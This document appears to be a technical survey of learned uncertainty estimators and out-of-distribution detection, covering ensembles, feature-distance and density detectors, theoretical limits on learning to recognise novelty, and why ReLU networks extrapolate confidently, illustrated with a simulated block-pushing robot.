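# Confident Errors Under Novelty: Shared Blind Spots of Learned Uncertainty Estimators

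## What uncertainty estimators measure, and which errors they miss

An uncertainty estimator gives each prediction of a machine-learning model a number that indicates how much to trust it. Engineers use these numbers to decide when a system should slow down, hand over to a person or decline to act. They are needed most in systems that learn in a simulator and then work in the physical world, since no simulator copies the world exactly. A *detector* turns the estimate into an alarm by mapping what the system observes to a score and firing when the score passes a threshold. The detector usually learns from the same data as the model it monitors, so both can fail in situations that the data doesn't cover.

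In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) studied a robot that learns in simulation to push a T-shaped block. Friction is the same in every training episode, and the block stops once the pusher leaves it. The robot then meets a simulated floor that looks identical but is slippery, so the block keeps sliding. The robot plans with a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what follows from a state and an action, which lets it test possible pushes before making one. Those predictions go wrong on the slippery floor, so the robot needs a number that rises when its predictions are wrong.

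### Confident errors and unconfident ones

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, sort a model's errors by the confidence that came with them. A *known unknown* is an input on which the model errs and its confidence is low. An *unknown unknown* is one on which the model errs and its confidence is high. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, draw the same line for classifiers. For the block it might look like this:

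| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidence high** | Ordinary success: a straight push on the training floor | Unknown unknown: the same push on the slippery floor |
| **Confidence low** | Needless caution: an unusual push that goes as predicted | Known unknown: a glancing hit on a corner, hard to predict even in training |

An error's row depends on the estimator, so a better estimator can move an error from the top row to the bottom without making the model more accurate.

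The table's columns concern error, which is different from novelty. An input is *in distribution* if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and *out of distribution* (OOD) otherwise. A model can be confidently wrong on an in-distribution input, and it can be right on an OOD one, for instance when the lights are dimmer but the block moves as before.

### Missing knowledge and chance

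The literature divides uncertainty into two sorts. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the process itself, such as grit that knocks the block about unpredictably. *Epistemic* uncertainty is due to missing knowledge, which more data could reduce. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, give the usual formula for separating them when the prediction is a number:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat y \mid x,\theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat y \mid x,\theta]\big)$$

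Here $x$ is the input, $\hat y$ is the prediction, and $\theta$ ranges over the models that training might have produced. The first term, the aleatoric estimate, is the spread that each model predicts around its own point prediction, averaged over models. The second term, the epistemic estimate, is the spread between the models' point predictions.

Neither term includes the true outcome. Suppose five models predict that a push will move the block 39, 40, 40, 40 and 41 millimetres. The variance between them is 0.4, a standard deviation of about 0.6 millimetres. If the block slides 80 millimetres, all five are wrong by about 40, but the epistemic estimate is still tiny. Statisticians split expected error into noise, variance and *bias*, which is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. Jiménez and colleagues argue that epistemic estimates necessarily leave out bias, because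 computing it requires the truth. A model that learns its own noise level can also count its systematic error as noise, which inflates the aleatoric estimate while the epistemic one stays low.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion using decision theory. They define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, where both the expectation and the choice of action are based on the model's own predictive distribution, which need not match reality. This definition gives the variance under squared error and the entropy under logarithmic loss.

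By the textbook definition, uncertainty about friction is epistemic, since a model trained on many floors could learn to tell them apart. But Khan and Šiljak point out that whether uncertainty is epistemic depends on the model's inputs. If the inputs do not reveal friction, it behaves like noise for that model, even if an engineer could easily measure it. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has ruled out every probability for an event except 0 and 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if defined as the number of models that remain. If it is defined as distance from the training data, the example does not settle it.

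### Thresholds, false alarms and AUROC

Suppose a detector gives five ordinary pushes scores of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9, and five pushes on the slippery floor scores of 3, 6, 7, 8 and 10. With an alarm threshold of 5.5, it flags one of the five ordinary pushes, a *false-alarm rate* of 20%, and four of the five slippery ones, a *detection rate* of 80%. Raising the threshold to 9.5 removes the false alarm but cuts the detection rate to 20%.

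AUROC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, lets researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, note that it equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Here the slippery push scores higher in 19 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.76. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that positive cases tend to score lower than negative ones.

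A detector with a good AUROC can still be a poor alarm. If one push in a thousand happens on a slippery floor, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate produces about fifty false alarms for, at best, one true alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for detectors on agents that learn by trial and error, sets most of its thresholds at a high percentile of the scores on clean data. This method controls the false-alarm rate without needing novel examples, but the detection rate remains unknown until something novel turns up.

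### Four families of detector

Classifiers have a built-in measure of confidence. The network computes a raw score $z_k$ for each label $k$, and the *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest probability, $\max_k p_k$, as a detector, treating low values as a warning. A common alternative is the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is high when the probability is spread over many labels. Both measure how undecided the model is among the labels it has. Since the probabilities must sum to one over those labels, the model may give one of them a high probability even when the object belongs to none. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. That was far too high as a probability, but the confidence still separated noise from digits fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.90,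 because most digits scored even higher.

It is not always a decent ranking. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that pass 95% of familiar images. On average, softmax confidence and its relatives missed more than 60% of the novel ones. (The paper reports this as a "false positive rate", because it counts familiar images as the positives; in the terms used here it is a miss rate at 5% false alarms.)

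*Ensemble disagreement* replaces one model with several. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained networks on the same data, five by default, each with its own random starting weights and its own random ordering of the examples. When the members predict a next state $\hat s^{(m)}$, the usual score is their spread around the average prediction $\bar s$:

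$$u = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|\hat s^{(m)}-\bar s\big\|^2$$

Ensemble disagreement measures how far a prediction depends on chance differences in training. Where data are thin, the networks' predictions tend to diverge, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found higher uncertainty on images from unfamiliar datasets. An ensemble is nearly the only way to estimate the block-pushing robot's uncertainty before it acts, because its world model outputs a single predicted state without probabilities. But all the members learned from data with the same friction value, so nothing in their training would make them disagree about friction, and Khan and Šiljak measured less disagreement on the slippery floor than before. More data of the same kind does not help. Li and colleagues observe that with unlimited familiar data, uncertainty about the model's parameters shrinks to zero, while the world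 still contains just as many novel inputs.

A third family looks inside the network. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the *features* $f(x)$, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, and measure their distance to the nearest class of training examples:

$$d(x) = \min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

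The vector $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ rescales each direction by how much the training data vary along it, so a small step counts as a long one in a direction where the data hardly vary. The resulting distance is called the *Mahalanobis distance*. The full method, which also adds a small perturbation to each input and combines several layers, did much better than earlier methods on some tests. For a network trained on the everyday objects of the CIFAR-100 dataset, it detected 90.9% of novel scenes from another dataset at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method.

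Distance in feature space can miss novel inputs when the features don't separate them from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis detector scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The network hadn't needed features that distinguish cats from dogs to classify its training images, so the dogs landed among the cats in feature space.

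The fourth family ignores the task and models the inputs. A *density* detector estimates how common an input is in the training data and uses $-\log \hat p(x)$ as its score. An *autoencoder* compresses the input to a short code and rebuilds it, and the score is the reconstruction error $\|x-g(f(x))\|^2$, where $f$ is now the compressor and $g$ the rebuilder. A network trained only on ordinary inputs should rebuild strange ones badly, but Mittag and colleagues warn that a capable autoencoder sometimes rebuilds those well too. For density detectors, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that likelihoods from deep generative models cannot, by themselves, identify the training set or inputs like it.

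Part of the problem is logical and would remain even with a perfect density model. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $x$ is novel depend on the ratio $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x)$, and training data supply only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example with two bell curves of equal width, with familiar inputs centred on 0 and novel ones on 2. The true density of the familiar inputs is the same at $-2$ and $+2$, so a detector based on it flags both equally, although nearly all novel inputs are positive. This detector ranks a random novel input as more suspicious than a random familiar one about 86% of the time. Using a badly wrong density, centred far to the left, raises that to 92%, but choosing it would require knowing where the novel inputs will fall.

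A further signal, the *prediction residual*, works differently from all four. It compares the predicted next state with the one that arrived:

$$r_{t+1} = \big\|s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}\big\|^2$$

The residual uses the observed outcome $s_{t+1}$, which the other scores lack. If the block slides 80 millimetres instead of the predicted 40, the residual is large whatever the ensemble's spread. But the residual is available only after the robot has pushed the block, so a planner can't use it to compare imagined pushes. Chance can also produce a large residual. One detector in the suite of Mittag and colleagues allows for this by sampling many possible next states from its model and keeping only the smallest error, so an outcome close to any of the samples counts as ordinary. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses estimates of prediction error to adapt a running robot's safety filter,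 the component that blocks dangerous actions.

### Changed inputs and changed rules

Write $p(x)$ for how often each input occurs and $p(y\mid x)$ for the rule that links inputs to outcomes. In *covariate shift* the first changes and the second stays put. New lighting over the table is an example: the images are unfamiliar, and the block moves exactly as before. In *concept shift* the rule changes and the inputs may look the same as ever. The slippery floor is the example here, since the same scene and the same push now lead somewhere else. (Usage varies. Li and colleagues contrast covariate shift with *semantic shift*, the arrival of classes absent from training.)

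Khan and Šiljak argue that ensemble spread in effect reflects $p(x)$, and so is unsuited to detecting a change in $p(y\mid x)$. The same argument applies to the other families of estimators whenever the score depends only on the input. Such a score may still detect the change, depending on what the input includes. A single photograph of the block is the same on both floors, but three consecutive frames differ once the block has begun to slide with nothing touching it. The input is then unfamiliar to a detector that reads the motion between frames. Concept shift for a detector that reads one frame can therefore be partly covariate shift for a detector that reads several.

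### Three meanings of "trained only on simulation"

A detector trained only on simulation may be able to flag a change nobody anticipated, depending on whether its parameters, its threshold, or all of its inputs come from simulation.

Suppose engineers fit the ensemble or the feature averages in the simulator, but run the detector on real observations and set its threshold using real, uneventful pushes. Detection is then possible in principle only if friction alters something in the observations and the score responds to it.

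If the threshold also comes from simulation, the false-alarm rate is no longer under control. If the real camera's noise added 4 to each of the ten scores above, the AUROC would stay at 0.76 because the order would not change, but four in five ordinary pushes would set off the alarm at the old threshold of 5.5. A shift in the other direction would silence the alarm. Small changes can shift features. Khan and Šiljak found a gap between the features of their live simulator images and those of their recorded training data, which also came from simulation. Passing the live images through the dataset's video codec cut the gap from about 0.03 to about 0.01.

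The hardest case is a detector whose inputs are all simulated. A planner that works in imagination gives the world model one real frame and a list of actions, and the model then predicts later frames from its own predictions. If two floors differ in friction but look the same in that first frame, the detector receives the same inputs for both, so any score it computes will also be the same. The residual between predicted and observed outcomes is unavailable because the actions haven't been taken yet.

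Different real observations can also become indistinguishable when a system represents them using a simulator's description of the world. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car trained in a simulator that contains no ambulances. A street with an ambulance and a street without one map to the same simulated state $s_{sim}$, and the car drives on in both. They call $s_{sim}$ a *blind spot* if the learned action is unacceptable in at least one real state that maps to it. A score computed from $s_{sim}$ cannot differ between the two streets, even after more training in that simulator. Their remedy is an *oracle*, such as a person, that sees the real state and can give the system correct answers at a cost.

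## What can be proved about recognising novelty from training data alone

The car that cannot register an ambulance is the extreme case of a general limit. When two worlds produce nearly identical observations, any detector can tell them apart only slightly better than by guessing, and a short calculation shows how much better. Even when the worlds look very different, engineers with data from only one of them must still decide which observations the detector should flag.

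### The ceiling set by the observations

Let $P_0$ be the distribution of whatever the detector observes on the training floor, and $P_1$ the distribution on the slippery floor. However complicated the detector is, its threshold divides all possible observations into a region $A$ that triggers the alarm and a remainder that does not. Its false-alarm rate is $P_0(A)$ and its detection rate is $P_1(A)$. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is the largest difference in probability over all possible regions:

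$$d = \sup_{B}\,\big|P_1(B)-P_0(B)\big|$$

Since $A$ is one of those regions, it follows at once that

$$P_1(A)-P_0(A)\le d.$$

If the distance is 0.03 and the detector has a 5% false alarm rate, it detects at most 8% of slippery episodes. A larger ensemble or a better score can't raise this limit, because any detector computed from the same observations flags some region of them, and the limit applies to every region.

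Suppose the robot sees one frame before it pushes, and the floors differ only in how often a glint appears, which is in 2% of frames on the training floor and 5% on the slippery one. The distance is 0.03. An alarm on every glint gives 5% detection at 2% false alarms. If 5% false alarms are allowed, the detector can also fire at random on about 3% of the frames without a glint, which raises detection to 7.9%, just under the 8% ceiling. The same distance limits the AUROC to $\tfrac12+d-\tfrac{d^2}{2}$, or about 0.53.

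The overall error rate has a floor too. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give it as an integral over the observations that both worlds can produce. If a fraction $\alpha$ of cases is novel, even a detector built with full knowledge of both worlds errs at least this often:

$$\int \min\{(1-\alpha)\,p_0(x),\ \alpha\,p_1(x)\}\,dx$$

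When half the episodes take place on each floor, this equals $(1-d)/2$, or 48.5% in the example. If only one episode in a thousand is slippery, the rule with the fewest errors never raises an alarm.

Extra observations can raise the upper bound. Over $n$ independent episodes on the same floor, the distance between the two records can grow to at most $1-(1-d)^n$, which is 46% for 20 episodes. But if the observations have exactly the same distribution on both floors, $d$ is zero however many of them the detector collects, and its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. This applies to a planner that works from a first frame that shows no effect of friction.

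### Choosing a region without seeing the alternative

A large distance means that some region separates the two worlds well, but engineers can't identify that region from the distance alone. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that infinitely many regions contain 95% of the familiar data. For a standard bell curve, a detector could reject everything beyond 1.96 in either direction, everything above 1.645, or everything between −0.063 and 0.063. All three give 5% false alarms, and the familiar data provide no reason to prefer one. People prefer to reject the tails because they expect novelty to be extreme, but that expectation doesn't come from the data.

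Novel inputs can fall inside any region the engineers accept. If the robot's camera freezes on one ordinary frame, the resulting stream differs almost completely from normal video, so $d$ is close to 1 and near-perfect detection is possible. But a detector that reads one frame at a time will accept the frozen frame every time, so its detection rate is zero. A detector that compares successive frames would catch this fault, but it has blind spots of its own.

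Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that a detector can do no better than chance on some new distributions if it reduces each input to a single score and gives some different inputs the same score. Moving probability among inputs that share a score creates a new distribution of inputs with exactly the same distribution of scores. The detector then cannot beat chance at any threshold, even if its designers knew the familiar distribution perfectly.

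Their example is a round two-dimensional bell curve with density as the score, so the score depends only on distance from the centre. One novel distribution moves every point along a circle around the centre until it lands on a diagonal line. The two distributions look clearly different when plotted, and a detector that flagged points on the diagonal would be perfect, since the bell curve almost never produces a point exactly on it. But the density detector has an AUROC of 0.5, because the move leaves each point's distance from the centre unchanged. Any other single-input score has similar failures elsewhere, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing detectors means little until someone specifies which novel distributions matter.

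### Why a perfect density model does not settle the matter

Rejecting whatever is rare in the training data can fail as a default, because a trained model may assign unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a model that computes an exact density for every image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits, which corresponds to a density $2^{3300}$ times higher for the unfamiliar images. A Glow trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits, which averaged 1.833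 against 2.958 for clothing. Two other types of generative model also failed in this way. However, a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the animals and vehicles.

There are competing explanations. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that a distribution's most likely points need not be the ones it usually produces. Suppose a coin that lands heads three times in four is tossed a hundred times. The most likely single sequence is a hundred heads, which is about 850 billion times more likely than any particular sequence with 75. But about $10^{23}$ sequences have 75 heads, so a typical run has around 75 heads, and a run of a hundred almost never occurs. House numbers might be like the hundred heads, with a higher likelihood than typical data. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs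 to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. The test succeeded in many of the cases where plain likelihood had failed, but for the same pair of datasets its performance varied drastically from one generative model to another.

Zhang and colleagues reject this account. They find it implausible that the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 could produce a house number, as the account requires. They also regard the choice of the typical set as arbitrary, because replacing one of its sequences of 75 heads with the sequence of a hundred heads gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable.

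They blame small errors in the model instead, and a toy example shows how small these errors can be. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 novel ones. A model learns this almost perfectly but shifts 1% of the probability from the familiar images to the novel ones. Each familiar image now has a probability of $0.99\times10^{-6}$ and each novel image $1.00\times10^{-6}$. Every novel image therefore ranks above every familiar one, which gives an AUROC of zero, although 99% of the images that the model generates are familiar and its average log-likelihood on familiar data has dropped by only 0.01. With just 100 novel images, a shift of 0.01% is enough. Generative models are usually checked for realistic samples and a good likelihood on held-out data, and these checks would hardly register such an error. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing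 Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, suggest that models like Glow fail because they learn correlations between neighbouring pixels that are not specific to the training images.

Would a model with no error at all solve the problem? Le Lan and Dinh argue that it would not, because density depends on the units of measurement. If an invertible function $f$ relabels the inputs, the density changes by the amount that $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around each point:

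$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

If a block's speed $x$ lies between 0 and 1 with density $2x$, slow pushes are rare, and a density detector rates a speed of 0.1 (density 0.2) as more novel than 0.9 (density 1.8). If the engineers record $x^2$, which is proportional to kinetic energy, the density is 1 everywhere and the detector can't rank the pushes. If they record $x^4$, the order reverses, because the slow push now has a density of 50 and the fast one about 0.6. The pushes are the same in all three cases. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak conditions, a change of coordinates can flatten any density in any number of dimensions. They argue that with unlimited data a detector's output should not depend on the choice of coordinates, so the prior knowledge that favours one representation should be made explicit.

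Zhang and colleagues answer that relabelling does not affect inputs that the familiar distribution never produces. Such inputs have zero density in every coordinate system, so a perfect model would flag them all. The dispute therefore depends on whether novel inputs lie outside the *support* of the familiar distribution, roughly the set of inputs it can produce. Zhang and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption for house numbers and photographs of animals, but they call it "untestable". It is plainly false for a slippery floor that looks like the old one.

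### When is novelty learnable at all?

The results so far concern particular scores. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether any learning algorithm could succeed. In their setting the algorithm receives $n$ labelled examples from $K$ familiar classes. It returns a classifier $h$ from some fixed collection $\mathcal H$, such as all the networks with a given architecture, and $h$ may assign an input to one of the $K$ classes or to an extra class, $K+1$, that means "novel". Test inputs are a mixture, with an unknown fraction $\alpha$ from a novel distribution that the algorithm has never sampled. The expected loss on the mixture is

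$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h).$$

Fang and colleagues call a pair of familiar and novel distributions a *domain*. Detection is learnable over a set of domains if one algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best classifier in $\mathcal H$ as $n$ grows, at a rate that holds for every domain in the set. The standard theory of supervised learning allows every possible distribution, but that requirement is too strong here because the training examples carry no information about the novel distribution.

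They derive a necessary condition, which they call the linear condition. For every domain and every $\alpha$,

$$\inf_{h} R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h} R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_{h} R^{\text{out}}(h).$$

The condition requires a single classifier to be close to the best on familiar inputs and also close to the best on novel ones. With one familiar class, accepting every input makes the first term on the right zero, and flagging every input makes the second zero. On the left side, the same classifier must handle both kinds of input. For the two floors that differ only in how often they glint, with $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the left side can't fall below 0.485. The condition fails wherever the familiar and novel distributions overlap and $\mathcal H$ contains those two trivial classifiers, so detection is not learnable over the set of all domains for any collection $\mathcal H$ that can return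 both verdicts. A parallel theorem covers AUROC.

Fang and colleagues prove that ruling out overlap is not enough to make detection learnable. Their theorem applies when $\mathcal H$ has a finite *VC dimension*, meaning that there is a largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet this condition, which is what makes ordinary supervised learning possible. For fully connected networks, they show that detection over all non-overlapping domains is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

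Digital images technically qualify as a finite set, since a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has $256^{12288}$ possible values, but this helps little in practice. On a finite set, a detector can memorise every input it has seen and flag the rest, but this works only if the sample is large compared with the number of inputs that occur. The theory also requires $\mathcal H$ to contain nearly every possible way of dividing the inputs into familiar and novel.

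Other positive results restrict the domains. With finitely many familiar distributions and bounded inputs, detection is learnable exactly when a *compatibility condition* holds, which requires that for each familiar distribution, one classifier is nearly optimal against all the novel distributions that might accompany it. Another result assumes that familiar and novel inputs together cover a fixed region, nowhere too thinly or too densely, and that some classifier in $\mathcal H$ makes no errors. This would exclude the frozen camera, whose distribution puts all its probability on one image. Detection is also learnable if a minimum distance separates novel inputs from familiar ones. Fang and colleagues leave open the case where the two are similar, and advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

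### Gaps in the sample, and no free lunch

Garov and Chaudhuri relax the definition of success from *uniform* to *non-uniform* learnability. Under uniform learnability, a sample size fixed in advance for a given accuracy must suffice for every domain under consideration. Non-uniform learnability lets the number of samples depend on the domain, as long as the algorithm eventually stops with a good detector. This helps in several cases, but assuming that familiar and novel inputs never coincide is still not enough to make detection learnable.

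Their proof relies on the gaps that any finite sample leaves. Suppose familiar inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the algorithm draws $M$ of them. Now consider a second case in which familiar inputs never fall in one narrow gap, and every novel input lands on the same point inside it. If the gap is so narrow that $M$ draws would almost certainly have missed it, the algorithm almost always receives the same sample in both cases and returns the same detector. If that detector accepts the point, it misses every novel input in the second case. The gap could be anywhere, so a detector that avoids this failure must reject nearly the whole interval from 0 to 1, which in the first case means false alarms on almost all inputs.

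For any algorithm, some non-overlapping domain therefore produces an expected error of at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. If a tenth of inputs are novel, this is 9%. A detector that never flags an input as novel is wrong 10% of the time, so no algorithm is guaranteed to improve on it by more than one percentage point. The example needs only detectors that accept every point in the interval except one, a collection with a VC dimension of 1. This refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, which implied that detection would be learnable in such a case.

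Their *no-free-lunch theorem* concerns large sets of inputs that could be divided between familiar and novel in any way. Suppose 200 of 300 inputs are familiar and 100 are novel, and every such division is possible. An algorithm that draws 100 different familiar examples is left with 200 inputs it has never seen, half familiar and half novel, with nothing to distinguish them. Flagging them all produces a 50% false-alarm rate, while accepting them all misses every novel input. The same construction works for a sample of any size, so no fixed sample size is enough, and no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below the smaller of $\alpha$ and $(1-\alpha)/2$.

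### Which assumptions restore learnability, and can simulation test them?

These theorems assume the worst possible domain for each algorithm. Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that nobody evaluates detectors this way in practice, and that existing methods work reasonably well on benchmarks. They suspect that an average-case analysis would give more positive results. This is a fair reply to the argument from gaps, because a wet floor is not chosen to fall between an algorithm's training examples. The reply doesn't apply to the total variation bound, which holds for each pair of worlds separately and involves no worst case. For example, a camera that doesn't record friction will miss a change in friction whether or not the change is adversarial.

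Structural assumptions offer firmer ground than an appeal to averages. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain the following results:

| Assumption | Does enough data eventually suffice? | Can engineers fix the sample size in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and novel inputs never coincide | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
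| They never coincide, and either the familiar or the novel density varies smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| They never coincide, and the familiar region is convex with a density | Yes | No |

"No" in the table means that the assumption alone gives no guarantee; particular cases may still be easy.

Under the distance assumption, the detector accepts everything within $\tau$ of a training example and flags the rest. It never misses a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region, though filling it can take a great deal of data. The proof divides the region into small cells and requires the sample to reach every cell that matters. If the region is ten times as wide as the gap, the upper bound on the number of cells is 800 in two dimensions and about $10^{18}$ in ten. Data confined to a small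 part of the space would need fewer, but camera images have thousands of dimensions. Measuring distance in a network's features reduces the dimension at the risk of losing the gap, as happened when Li and colleagues found dogs among the cats in feature space.

Smoothness works in a similar way, because a novel density that is zero at familiar points and can't rise abruptly puts little probability near them. Convexity means that any point on the straight line between two familiar inputs is also familiar, so a detector can accept everything between its training examples. This fails if most of the data lie on the rim of a disc. A polygon through finitely many rim points touches the rim only at its corners, so the detector would flag nearly every new input from the rim as novel. Requiring the familiar data to have a density rules out this case.

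Engineers can test some of these conditions on simulation data. To check convexity, they can average two training frames. If the block is in different places, the average shows two half-transparent blocks, which the simulator never renders, so convexity fails for raw images. It may well hold for the block's coordinates. The density requirement is also doubtful for images, because a simulator that renders each picture from a few sampled numbers confines its output to a thin surface in the space of all pixel values. A maximum width is easy to establish because pixel values are bounded.

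But every row of the table also assumes something about where novel inputs lie relative to familiar ones, and no amount of familiar data can test that assumption. A trained detector still scores every input, including those far from any training example. Those scores depend on how the architecture extrapolates. ReLU networks, for instance, extrapolate linearly. Engineers can get partial evidence about where novel inputs lie by varying the simulator, for instance by lowering the friction and measuring how far the observations move. This gives an estimate of $d$ or $\tau$ for friction as the simulator models it and for the sensors it includes, but not for a loose wheel or a warped table that nobody thought to simulate.

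## Why networks trained alike extrapolate alike

An ensemble gives a warning only when its members disagree, so its value as a detector depends on how often they make the same mistake. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation between the two. Let $y$ be the truth, $f_m$ the prediction of member $m$, and $\bar f$ the average of all $M$ predictions. Then

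$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1M\sum_{m}(f_m-y)^2-\frac1M\sum_{m}(f_m-\bar f)^2.$$

The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their disagreement, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the *ambiguity*. This follows from writing $f_m-y$ as $(f_m-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)$, squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero.

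Suppose the truth is 10 and three ensemble members predict 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1. Their average squared error is 36.0067 and their disagreement is 0.0067, which leaves a squared error of 36 for the ensemble. Predictions of 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 would have the same disagreement, but the ensemble's error would be zero. If a thousand more members from the same training procedure also predict values near 4, the estimate of the disagreement becomes more precise but the ensemble's squared error stays near 36.

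High disagreement guarantees that some members are badly wrong, because the left side of the equation can't be negative and so the disagreement can't exceed the members' average squared error. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training examples for five networks learning a square wave. At each step they added whichever of 800 random inputs caused the most disagreement, and the networks learned the wave significantly better than from random examples. Low disagreement doesn't guarantee that the members are right. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that strongly biased networks compute very similar functions and so agree even outside the training set.

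### One straight line per outer region

A *ReLU* unit, the standard building block of many networks, outputs $\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. For any given input, some units are on and the rest are off. Across all inputs with the same on/off pattern, the network computes a single affine map, $f(x)=Vx+a$. There are finitely many patterns, so the network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$.

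In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. The resulting path cannot leave a convex region and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the path eventually enters one that extends to infinity and stays there. From then on, the score for label $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. The gap between the top label and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the softmax probability of the top label tends to 1. With two labels and a gap of $0.2\alpha$, the confidence is 88% at $\alpha=10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=50$.

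The theorem requires that no two rows of $V$ be identical, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Dividing all the scores by a constant "temperature", a common remedy for overconfidence, only raises the $\alpha$ at which the network becomes overconfident. The theorem doesn't directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum, so $\alpha$ cannot grow forever.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the straight line begins almost at once, which a finite number of regions alone does not guarantee. They prove that along any direction from the origin, the slope of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ at distance $t$. The proof assumes infinite width and infinitely small training steps, but straight lines also fitted the predictions of ordinary networks of various depths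 and widths outside the training range, with an $R^2$ above 0.99. In the theorem, the final slope depends on the training data and the direction. Networks trained on the same data should therefore continue along similar lines, with some variation from their random starting weights.

For example, suppose three networks learn $y=x^2$ from inputs between −3 and 3, and leave the point $(3, 9)$ with slopes of 5.8, 6.0 and 6.2:

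| Input | Truth | Three predictions | Error of the average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 26.4, 27.0, 27.6 | 9 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 900 | 165.6, 171.0, 176.4 | 729 | 4.4 |

Between the two rows, the spread grows ninefold and the error 81-fold. An alarm based on the spread may still go off, because the spread increases with distance. But the spread becomes a worse estimate of the error as distance increases.

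Smoother units can have the same problem. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the same parabola using GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. At $x=200$ it predicted about 1,100, but the true value is 40,000. With sigmoid units, whose output has a ceiling, the predictions leveled off instead.

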